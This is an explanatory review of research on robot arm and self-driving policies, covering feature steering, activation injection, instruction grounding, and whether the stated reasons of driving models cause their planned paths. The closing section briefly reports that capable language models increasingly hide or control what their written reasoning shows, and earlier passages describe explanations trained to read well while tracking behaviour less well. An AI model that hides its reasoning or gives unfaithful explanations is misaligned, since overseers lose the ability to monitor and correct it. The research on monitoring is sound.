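The researchers compared multi-dimensional features with SAE features on a robot that had to put an object in a basket. They edited two or three features at the noun in the instruction to make the robot pick up a different object, such as a banana instead of an apple. The robot completed the altered task in 93.3% of 60 trials with multi-dimensional features and in 75.0% with SAE features. SAE features did better in another test, which edited what the policy saw in the image and measured only the predicted movement. They reproduced 97.3% of the intended shift in new scenes, compared with 84.6% for multi-dimensional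 features, but the edit took nearly twice as many features.

One feature in π0.5 became active after a missed grasp, when the arm was about to open its gripper and try again. The researchers found the moments in the demonstrations that activated this feature, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens, and retrained the policy so that it did not learn from them. They then closed the gripper by hand before a grasp. The retrained policy took 12.9 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for the unmodified policy and 4.3 seconds for a policy retrained with random moments left out. It still completed all 20 ordinary trials.

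The feature thus led back to the particular demonstrations behind a behaviour, and retraining confirmed that the behaviour depended on them.

### Steering a real arm

Jin and colleagues also tested features on a physical robot instructed to approach either red or yellow chips on a table. Suppressing selected features in the last layer of the action expert left the hand further from the named chips, and stronger suppression increased the distance. Results for earlier layers were noisier. The features affect whether the arm reaches the right chips, but the hand may stop further away only because it is moving badly. Jin and colleagues do not claim that they can choose which colour the arm approaches.

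They deliberately kept the edits mild. In simulation, the success rate fell from normal to near zero within a narrow range of α, and edits that were too strong made the arm swing unstably until time ran out. On hardware, such movements could damage the robot or injure someone nearby.

The danger also limits what researchers can learn from the tests. They learn most about a feature by strengthening the edit until the behaviour changes, but on a real arm they have to stop early. If nothing has happened by then, the feature may be irrelevant or the edit too weak. Simulation doesn't fully solve this, because Jin and colleagues had to train new SAEs on the real robot's activations, and a setting that is safe for one SAE's features may not be safe for another's. An edit can also be dangerous when the feature is named correctly. The arm that pushed the basket aside was moving to its goal, which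 matched the feature's name.

Limits on the commanded movement can catch some of these cases, whatever happens inside the network. In simulation, Buurmeijer and colleagues found that such limits worked well for controlling how high the arm lifted an object, but a simple height limit can't make a robot pick up a mug by its handle.

Häon and colleagues used a safer procedure for their speed test. For every camera image, the computer calculated both the steered and unsteered movements, but the arm carried out only the unsteered ones. This let them compare the two without the edit putting anyone at risk. However, the procedure shows only the next movement an edit would cause.

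## Testing whether a robot arm follows its instruction or repeats a movement

Suppose a robot arm has learned to put a can of soup in a basket from demonstrations in which the can was always in about the same place. The arm may be locating the can, or it may only be repeating a movement that ends there. We can't tell which from its success rate or from the single features described in the previous section. This is a question of *grounding*, the link between a word or an internal feature and the physical object, place or movement it stands for. The explanation "the arm is reaching for the soup" is false if the arm would make the same movement without the soup there.

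### Moving things in the test scene

LIBERO tests policies on the tasks they trained on, with the objects starting in almost the same places. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all score above 90% on it. When *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the objects farther, OpenVLA and π0 completed no tasks, and π0.5 succeeded in at most 38% of rollouts. The arm tended to go to the object's old position. In one task, the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing that the arm was supposed to pick up, and the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle had been. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. It also made almost the same movement when the instruction was "xxx".

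Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for three of them.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
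| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Noise in the images | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Layout of the objects | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% |

The result for the starting pose is what we would expect from a memorised movement. These policies output small shifts of the hand, so repeating the same shifts from a different start ends in the wrong place. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell to almost zero, so the policies do depend on the images. But a policy could use them mainly to recognise the scene, and then produce the movement that belongs to it.

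More recent scores on LIBERO-Plus are much higher. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives π0.5 a total of 84.6%, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model. These totals are weak evidence of how well a policy handles moved objects. Layout is only one of the seven changes, and it combines moving the target with adding irrelevant objects, and several policies handle the added objects well. π0.5 scored at most 38% when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects, and *ΔWAM* acknowledges that its method does not solve large rearrangements of the scene. Looking at position changes separately gives a better test of whether a policy finds objects. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) does this, with 200 rollouts for each type of change in each suite.

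### Playing one task's activations during another

Grant and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures inside the network. Their method, *activation injection*, replaces a policy's activations in one rollout with those recorded in another:

1. Let the policy complete task A, and record its activations at every step.
2. Start task B, with B's scene and B's instruction.
3. At each step, overwrite the activations in certain layers with those recorded at the same step of A.
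4. Let the network finish its calculation and the arm carry out the result. Then take new camera images and repeat.

In symbols, step 3 is

H(B, ℓ, t) ← H(A, ℓ, t)

where H stands for the activations of layer ℓ at time t. In π0.5, the team overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert for all 50 planned actions.

The researchers reasoned that if the injected activations represent the idea of task A, the policy should perform that task with the objects it now sees. If they represent a path, the arm should move to where task A's objects used to be.

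To measure which task the arm followed, they compared its action aₜ with the actions from ordinary rollouts of A and B:

Δₜ = cos(aₜ, aₜᴬ) − cos(aₜ, aₜᴮ)

The cosine is 1 when two actions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the arm's action has a cosine of 0.9 with A's and 0.3 with B's, Δ is 0.6 and the arm is following A. Cases with Δ between −0.05 and 0.05 are near-ties and are left out. The *override rate* is the share of the remaining cases with Δ above 0.05.

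| Model | Rollouts | Success at task B | Override rate | Override rate with near-ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (different measure) |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| ACT | 10 | 70.0% | 0.0% | not reported |

Leaving out near-ties makes no difference for π0.5, where they are only 0.3% of steps. In X-VLA they are 60%, so its 99.8% covers fewer than half of the steps. GR00T's 6.7% was measured on 180 rollouts by comparing the hand's velocity instead of the action, so the fall from 57.0% isn't mainly due to ties. X-VLA's rate by the velocity measure is 52.8% with near-ties counted. ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions, was meant as a control, but the injection didn't change its actions at all, so only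 five of the six models provide evidence.

The two middling rates are averages of very different results. In SmolVLA, injection into the action expert gave 78.6% and injection into the part that reads images and text gave 25.6%. GR00T's rate was 85.6% in the Goal suite, 52.2% in the Object suite and 33.3% on long tasks. The injection made both models fail every time at task B, the task they were given, but often didn't make them do the other task instead.

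### Controls for the disturbance itself

Grant and colleagues tested whether any strong disturbance makes a policy fall back on a familiar movement. They injected random directions into π0.5, in the same layers and with the same strength as the real recordings. In 50 rollouts, 22% followed A, 42% followed B and 36% followed neither clearly. When the team assigned each rollout to the task it resembled more, half went to A, as expected by chance. In a repeat with 200 rollouts, 45.5% did. The effect of the real recordings therefore depends on their content, not only on the disturbance.

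In another control, the researchers shuffled the recorded steps, so that the arm received activations from the middle of task A before those from its beginning. The override rate fell only from 100% to 87.0%. A shuffled recording can't reproduce A's route in order, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show that the arm followed the route. They therefore also compared the shapes of whole paths, allowing for differences in speed. By this measure, π0.5's path was closer to A's in 90.7% of rollouts in the Goal suite and 86.4% in the Spatial suite, but in only 45.8% of 24 rollouts of long tasks. They attribute the last figure to injected rollouts that ended early.

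### The same test on a real arm

The team then trained π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, with 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. The model succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary trials. For the injection test, the team used two of the tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. The table shows how often the arm carried out the task it had not been instructed to do.

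| What the team injected | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of equal strength | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight unsuccessful trials, the arm also began by reaching for the toy, but it failed to grip the soft material and then moved off course.

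For the last test, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had stood during the recording. With the recording injected, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. It closed its gripper on air, or picked up the wrong block if one was there.

### A recording of a finished movement

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies store movements bound to absolute positions in the workspace. The injection results are weaker evidence for this than the percentages suggest. Layer 17 is the last of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, which are numbered from 0. If all of that layer's activations come from a recording, nothing in the current camera image can reach the output. The paper's appendix confirms this, reporting that the network output exactly the recorded action when the team reused both the activations and the random numbers from which π0.5 starts each movement.

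A policy that located every object perfectly would do the same. While performing task A, it would use the camera to work out a path to A's objects, and its last layer would hold that path. Replaying that layer in another scene would make the arm follow the old path. The 50 trials with the moved object have the same limitation, because the injected layers contained no information about the object's new position. The experiments show that the final layers hold a movement, not a goal that the policy could still adapt to the scene, but they don't show how the policy arrived at that movement.

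The comparison between models is also problematic because the researchers could replace only part of what each layer in SmolVLA passes on, so some information from the current scene still got through. They suggest that SmolVLA resists injection because of how its two parts are interleaved, but the weaker intervention could also explain its lower rate.

Blending the recording with the live activations is more informative, because the scene can then still affect the movement. When the recording made up a quarter of the blend, 4 of 35 rollouts of π0.5 followed A, and when it made up half, 34 did. The recording may have dominated the equal blend because the arm soon left B's usual path, after which the live activations no longer produced a familiar movement that could bring it back.

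The better evidence for memorised positions comes from rollouts without any injection, such as those in which the arm tried to grasp a bottle that wasn't there. However, when Grant and colleagues moved the object in the UR10e tests without injection, the policy reached for it in its new place. The paper gives no count for this comparison, but the result suggests that this version of π0.5 could find an object 10 to 15 cm from its old position.

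### Changing what the robot is told

Researchers can change the instruction without altering the network's internals. Grant and colleagues left the instruction blank and counted how often the arm still did the intended task.

| Model and suite | Correct instruction | Blank instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5, Spatial | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| π0.5, Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 100.0% | 96.0% |
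| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, Object | 93.0% | 70.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, Goal | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA, Object | 89.2% | 0.0% |

In the Object suite, the objects on the table largely reveal the task. The Goal suite has ten tasks in one scene, so the image can't show which one is wanted, and without an instruction π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as guessing. The policies therefore use the instruction when they need it to choose among known tasks. Fei and colleagues concluded that such models tend to ignore instructions completely. They saw a large drop in OpenVLA-OFT's performance only on long tasks, but Grant and colleagues also saw one in the Goal suite.

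A robot policy can use an instruction to choose a familiar task without understanding the instruction. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary instruction. This is a striking failure for a robot that shares a room with people, but the policy had probably never seen how to respond to "do not", because demonstrations normally show a robot doing what the instruction says. In another test, Fei and colleagues changed the named target to a different object in the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object.

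The network nevertheless contains information about the instruction, since probes on its late layers could tell the types of instruction apart (correct, blank, negated and so on) with over 99% accuracy. This is an easy task for a probe because a blank instruction or the word "don't" leaves an obvious trace, so the result doesn't show that the policy represents what the negation means.

Grant and colleagues tested whether the policy uses such information by replacing the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then added a single direction, derived from the difference between the true instruction and the filler, to the activations in an early layer of the part of π0.5 that reads images and text. The arm completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 139 with the true instruction. Similar edits worked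 in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. Here the information controls behaviour, at least when no other instruction competes with it and the robot already knows the task.

### Where the instruction enters the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined the action generators of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of GR00T. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten long LIBERO tasks and altered the instructions in five ways, using synonyms, more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions ("right" for "left"), objects that weren't in the scene, and a blank.

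For each altered instruction, they restored the original activations in one layer at a time and measured the effect on the prediction:

effect(ℓ) = M(layer ℓ restored) − M(nothing restored)

M is the prediction's error, measured against the movement in the demonstration. A large effect means the layer carries information from the instruction that matters for the movement. Running the network again for every layer is slow, so for most of the study the effects were estimated from gradients, and selected layers were checked with the full method.

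Reversing directions or blanking the instruction strongly affected both models, while naming an absent object had little more effect than using a synonym. In GR00T, the instruction mattered most in roughly the first ten of 32 layers. In π0.5, it mattered in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. The layer results for π0.5 are uncertain because the estimates hardly matched the full method (a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T). For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative.

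The study partly agrees with Grant and colleagues. Both found that early layers matter in π0.5, where edits to the instruction's activations succeeded in layers 2 and 5 but failed in layers 9 and 13. The weak response to absent objects is also consistent with the arm picking up soup when told to pick up salad dressing.

The two studies seem to differ on how sensitive the policies are to language, but they measured different things. Wulff and Cangelosi looked at one predicted movement at a time, without having the robot carry it out. A blank instruction strongly affected π0.5's predictions on the long tasks. But a prediction can shift without causing the task to fail, and Grant and colleagues found that the robot still completed 56.6% of its rollouts on such tasks without an instruction.

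A strong effect from altering the instruction does not show that the model understood the words. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a policy that correctly went right when the instruction was changed to "right" would show a large error, as would a confused one. They recommend rollouts in which the altered instruction has its own correct outcome.

### No grounding, or too few scenes?

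Most of these tests used policies that had been further trained on a few scenes. Perhaps the original model connects words to objects quite well, and the further training weakens that connection. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this by training π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations of a single task, such as putting the right-hand cup in a box. They then asked for the left-hand cup in the same scene. After ordinary training, the arm kept taking the right-hand cup. They call this *lock-in*.

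Their remedy adds no demonstrations and has two parts. During training, a penalty keeps the weights of the image encoder close to their original values. When the robot acts, the policy calculates its movement under both the old and the new instruction, and the difference is exaggerated:

v = v_old + w · (v_new − v_old)

Here v is the direction in which the model refines the movement at each stage. With w = 1, the formula uses only the new instruction, and a larger w gives the change in wording more influence.

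| Method | New objects (3 tasks) | New positions (4 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 55 of 60 | 51 of 80 |
| Penalty only | 50 of 60 | 0 of 80 |
| Exaggeration only | 18 of 60 | 0 of 80 |

(One of the four position tasks, opening a door labelled with a picture, also changed the object named.)

In the row for the penalty alone, the policy never went to the new position, but exaggerating its own response to the new words redirected it in most trials. The instruction was therefore affecting the calculation in the right direction, but too weakly to change the outcome, so a test of behaviour alone would have detected no grounding.

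Keeping the image encoder stable also helped with moved objects. In one task, the robot succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with objects in new places when both parts of the remedy were used, and in 4 of 20 without the penalty. Huang and colleagues therefore attribute much of the problem to changes in the image encoder. Grant and colleagues instead attribute it to a later stage, where the policy generates its movements, because their probes could still identify the type of instruction. But those probes didn't identify the position of the cup, so the encoder could have lost information about the scene without affecting their accuracy.

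If narrow training is the cause, more varied training should help, and it does to some extent. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional rollouts with varied scenes, which raised its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a version of π0.5 trained on the large DROID dataset stacked the blocks in the new order in 18 of 20 trials. But it chose the left-hand cup in only 11 of 20, about chance level, and never opened the correct labelled door.

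The amount of data seems to matter less than its variety. Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations from the Goal suite, and injection overrode the task in 54 of 54 rollouts at each size. They expect more varied data to lower the override rate. But if overwriting the last layers amounts to playing back a recording, the rate should stay high however well the policy has learned to find objects. Moving the objects without injecting anything would be a better test of varied training.

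The researchers list several other limits. They compared different models only in simulators, and their real-arm test covers one model and one pair of tasks. They made only simple changes to the instructions. They also can't tell whether the movements are tied to the workspace or to the whole scene, which they could have tested by shifting everything in the simulator together.

Newer models are trained on far more varied material. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to π0.5 that also learns from failed attempts, other robots and videos of people. Besides the instruction, the model can receive a generated picture of how the scene should look a few moments later. Because this picture is based on the current camera view, it can show the robot which object the instruction refers to and where that object is now. Ai and colleagues report that the model follows varied instructions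 in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen, and that it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer when coached one step at a time in spoken-style language.

A policy that only repeated movements tied to fixed positions could hardly work in an unfamiliar kitchen. A policy that does work there might still be adapting a large stock of memorised movements without combining skills in new ways. Grant and colleagues call this an unexplored question.

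## Driving models that state their reasons in words

Developers of driving systems have trained networks to write sentences such as "slowing down for the pedestrian at the crossing". Since 2025, several groups have tested whether these sentences affect how the car moves.

### A driving instructor's account

An early attempt came from Berkeley, with funding from the DARPA programme. For *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues paid people online to watch almost 7,000 dashcam videos and imagine they were driving instructors. The annotators wrote what the driver was doing ("The car is moving into the left lane") and, separately, why ("because the school bus in front of it is stopping"). The dataset, BDD-X, has over 26,000 such pairs. Researchers still use it, and *X-Blocks* (2026) calls it a benchmark.

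Kim and colleagues trained one network, the controller, to predict acceleration and changes of course, and a second network to explain its behaviour in a sentence. They distinguished *introspective* explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state, from *rationalisations*, which only justify what it did. The controller gives each region of the image an attention weight. In the introspective versions, the second network either used the same weights or was penalised in training for departing from them. In the rationalising version, it received the controller's output but weighted the image independently. In one video, the controller attended to the vehicle in front. The introspective versions wrote that this vehicle was moving slowly, while the rationalising version wrote that the car was turning right.

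Human judges then rated explanations for 250 clips. They accepted 66.0% from the better introspective version, 62.4% from the other and 64.0% from the rationalising version. The better introspective version therefore beat the rationalising one by only five clips. The judges could tell only whether a reason suited the video, so this was a test of plausibility. The introspective sentences were also closer to the annotators' wording, but the annotators had explained a human driver. Kim and colleagues point out that nobody can collect the controller's own reasons for comparison.

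### How NVIDIA labelled causes

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a much larger system, built by the chip maker NVIDIA, that writes a reason and then plans the car's path. NVIDIA's researchers found three faults in earlier datasets of driving explanations. Some explanations gave vague advice, such as to be cautious, and some cited irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather. Others named causes that appeared only after the decision, which the annotator knew about from watching the whole clip.

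Their own labels, which they call a *chain of causation*, keep the past and future apart:

1. Find a clip with a clear driving decision, and mark a moment that is usually half a second before the driver reacts.
2. From the two seconds before that moment, list whatever could have influenced the decision, such as a stopped car ahead.
3. From the six seconds after it, choose what the driver did from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering, with at most one of each.
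4. Write a short explanation that links the decision to causes from step 2.

The dataset covers 700,000 video segments. People checked roughly a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the rest. GPT-5 also graded a sample by answering true-or-false questions, and it agreed with human graders 92% of the time. In GPT-5's grading, the dataset's causal links scored 132.8% higher than those in free-form explanations.

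The separation in time rules out causes that the driver could not yet have seen. But the annotator, human or machine, still has to infer from outside why the driver braked. In Kim and colleagues' terms, the labels are rationalisations. A model that imitated them perfectly would write what a good observer would write about a human driver.

### A sentence first, then a path

Alpamayo-R1 takes images from two front cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. A vision-language model writes the reason, and an action expert like the one in π0.5 then refines random numbers into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second. The order is

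images → past motion → reason → path

and each item can depend on everything before it. The reason can therefore affect the path, but it doesn't have to. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, every layer of the action expert draws on the images, the motion history and the text together. If a pedestrian is visible in the images, the action expert can brake for her whatever the sentence contains.

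Writing the reason is also slow. It takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds that a complete calculation needs on a high-end graphics card, and the usual limit is 100. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addresses the problem of fitting such models into a car's own computer.

### Rewarding words that match the movement

After the model was trained by imitation, its words often did not match its movements. In one example, it correctly wrote that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but in its planned path the car stopped halfway and never started again. NVIDIA's researchers therefore added reinforcement learning with several rewards.

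For the consistency reward, a program translates the planned path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", then compares them with the intended manoeuvre it extracts from the text. The reward is 1 if they agree on both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise, including when the program can't interpret the text. For a separate reward, a large reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5 against the label. The table shows the results for a small version of Alpamayo-R1 with half a billion parameters. "Path error" is the average distance from the human driver's path.

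| Training | Grade for the text | Agreement of text and path | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| + reward for the text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| + reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| + reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding only good text raised the text's grade by almost half but made it a worse guide to the car's movement. Someone who judges explanations by reading them could therefore be misled.

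The consistency reward fixed this, but it checks only whether the text and path match. Training can produce a match by making the path follow the text, or by making the text better predict a path that the images would have produced anyway. Either change would raise the score from 0.62 to 0.85, but the text helps cause the movement only in the first case.

The score also may not carry over to larger models. NVIDIA's model card for the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 repeats the 37% improvement in consistency from this small model, next to an internal note, apparently left in by mistake, to update the number.

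### In the simulator and on the road

NVIDIA's researchers compared Alpamayo-R1 with a model trained on the same clips without the reasons. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11%, compared with 17% for the other model. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference smaller than the margins of error of two to three points. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km, but was nearly the same for both models (0.86 and 0.87 km) when the researchers excluded close encounters that weren't the car's fault. On recorded difficult scenes, the best of Alpamayo-R1's six predicted paths was 12% closer to the human driver's path than the other model's best. A test car also drove through city traffic without human intervention, though the paper doesn't give the distance.

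Even a large improvement in performance would not show that the stated reasons are faithful. Foutter and colleagues distinguish whether reasoning improves performance from whether it reflects the process that produced the action. For example, learning to write about traffic cones may make a network better at detecting them, and the network could keep that benefit even if it stopped generating the text.

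The latest large model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and can use up to seven cameras. NVIDIA reports that it scored 1.50 ± 0.13 in 913 simulated scenes, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5. On a benchmark for written reasoning about traffic, it scored 0.433, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.414, and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model not built to drive, scored 0.502. The benchmark evidently measures the quality of the commentary, which a model can produce without controlling a vehicle. NVIDIA presents the text as insight into why the model made a decision, but does not report how well the text agrees with the model's path.

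Good driving scores don't require such a large model either. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a camera-only policy with 68 million parameters that scores higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the same simulator.

NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* recommends using the large model to teach smaller ones that run in cars, to write labels, and to judge other models' driving. When it writes labels, it normally receives the path the car later took, so, like the BDD-X annotators, it explains behaviour it didn't produce. NVIDIA (2026) also published a guide in December to using Alpamayo for robot navigation, so explanations of this kind are spreading beyond cars.

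### Rewriting the reason

Researchers can test whether the words influence the path by changing only the words. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reason, edited it, and had the model plan a path with the same images and random seed. They either deleted the reason, replaced it with meaningless filler, inserted a decision from another scene, or reversed the decision. To reverse a decision, for example, they changed "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side".

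Any change of wording can disturb a network a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect of an edit = shift in path after the edit − shift in path after a paraphrase

The table gives this effect in metres, averaged along the path. The last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model | Deleted | Filler | Another scene's decision | Reversed by rewriting | Reversed by template | Cameras blanked |
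|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

(ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes.)

ORION and AutoVLA depend more on having some text than on what the text means. Deleting the reason moved AutoVLA's path by 0.67 m, while reversing the decision moved it by at most 0.26 m. Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its reason changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, but substituting a false reason moved the path by about half a metre or more.

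According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 they tested was trained only by imitation, and Alpamayo 1.5 differs only in that it was also trained with reinforcement learning. Alpamayo 1.5 responded strongly to all three false decisions and Alpamayo-R1 to just one, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened the influence of the words. That would support NVIDIA's method, though the evidence comes from only one pair of models.

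The researchers call the link between words and movement weak because the largest effect is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. This standard seems harsh. A nudge within a lane moves a car by less than a metre, so an average shift of 0.64 m could be most of the movement described by a false sentence about a nudge. The measure also doesn't show whether the path shifted in the direction the new sentence described.

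### Agreement without influence

Manalu and colleagues also took unedited outputs whose text described an upcoming move to the left or right, and checked which side the path ended on.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first set of scenes | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, second set of scenes | 66 of 74 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) |

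AutoVLA's text agrees with its movement about nine times in ten, but reversing the text hardly changes the movement. Most likely, the two have a common cause. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, so an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. A passenger could therefore use the text to predict a turn, but a safety engineer would not correct the car's movement by correcting a wrong sentence.

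Alpamayo 1.5 responds more to the meaning of its text, but its stated direction predicted which side its path ended on no better than chance. The measure may partly explain this, because a car that nudges left around a parked van and then follows a bend to the right ends up on the right. AutoVLA's paths for "left" and "right" typically ended about 7 m apart, so its text probably concerned larger manoeuvres, which are easier to score. NVIDIA's agreement score of 0.85 came from a different model and a program that compares the manoeuvres along the path, so it doesn't directly contradict the Alpamayo 1.5 result.

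The researchers then erased the object named in the reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images and ran the model again. None of the new reasons mentioned the erased object, which is good evidence that the text responds to the scene. The planned movement did not always change with the text. In one case, after the truck was erased, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its reason from "nudge right" to "nudge left" but planned almost the same path, which can't have matched both reasons. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

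Other studies of driving models had similar results. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that removing the reasoning barely changed the paths two models planned, as long as they had the images and the car's recent motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gave GPT-4o false written information about the driving situation. The model correctly wrote that the car was moving straight in its lane, then planned a path that followed the false information. The paper concludes that the reasoning is a plausible by-product and not a cause of the plan. Alpamayo 1.5's response to false reasons suggests that this isn't true of every model.

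### Robot arms that write before they move

In 2024, Zawalski and colleagues introduced *embodied chain-of-thought* for robot arms. Before each movement, their version of OpenVLA writes a plan, the current subtask, the direction to move, and the positions of the gripper and nearby objects in the image. This raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points on tasks that differed from its training. A stated position is easier to check than a stated motive because anyone can compare it with the image, but a correct position doesn't show that the arm used the text to find the object.

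Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) also writes out its thinking between movements, which the company says makes the robot's behaviour more transparent. A humanoid robot using the newer Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November 2026, picked and packed car parts with 96% success. This success rate doesn't measure whether what a robot writes guides its movements.

Two studies of another arm policy, DeepThinkVLA, at first appear to contradict each other. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), which replaced the policy's written reasoning during simulated tasks, the text showed no benefit. The success rate was 89.0% with correct reasoning, 90.0% with gibberish and 91.0% with none. Reversing the gripper action described in the text changed the arm's approach to the object by an average of 0.1 mm.

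*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave the same policy an instruction with the named objects swapped, then inserted the reasoning the policy writes for the correct instruction. This restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the swap. The test used the Goal suite of LIBERO, where the scene alone doesn't reveal the task.

The difference probably depends on what other information the policy has. When the instruction is correct and the scene is familiar, the policy can work out the movement without its own text, so replacing that text with gibberish does no harm. But the text can determine which task the arm performs if the instruction is wrong and the image fits several tasks. The same model's stated reasons can therefore affect its movements in some situations and not in others, and a test in easy scenes could miss an influence that matters in ambiguous ones.

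Another test is to vary whether the words come before or after the action, since words that come after an action can't have caused it. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that pushes blocks around a table to describe its next step either before or after acting. The descriptions were about equally close to the reference sentences in both orders (with the action first, one measure of word overlap rose from 0.51 to 0.52 and another fell from 0.15 to 0.13). The directions of movement were slightly more accurate with the action first, but poor in both cases. A sentence can therefore describe a movement about equally well whether or not it could have influenced that movement.

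### The comparison with language models

Researchers also use written reasoning to monitor language models, and it is becoming a weaker guide there too. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

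Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't reach the answer without it, as in a long calculation that it has to write out. Driving rarely requires written reasoning. A network can plan six seconds of movement directly from the images, and Alpamayo 1.5 plans almost the same path when its written reason is deleted. Driving models thus already have the weakness that the institute describes in language models, but the cause is simpler, since they never needed the words to drive.

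Because a driving model plans its path several seconds ahead, a program like the one behind NVIDIA's consistency reward could compare the model's stated reason with the path before the car follows it. A text-only answer often can't be checked this way. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions such safety checks during driving as a possible use of the text. A mismatch would be a reason to slow down or alert someone, even though the program couldn't tell whether the stated reason or the path was wrong. The program would miss cases where both are wrong in the same way, such as when the model fails to detect a cyclist, writes that the road is clear and accelerates.

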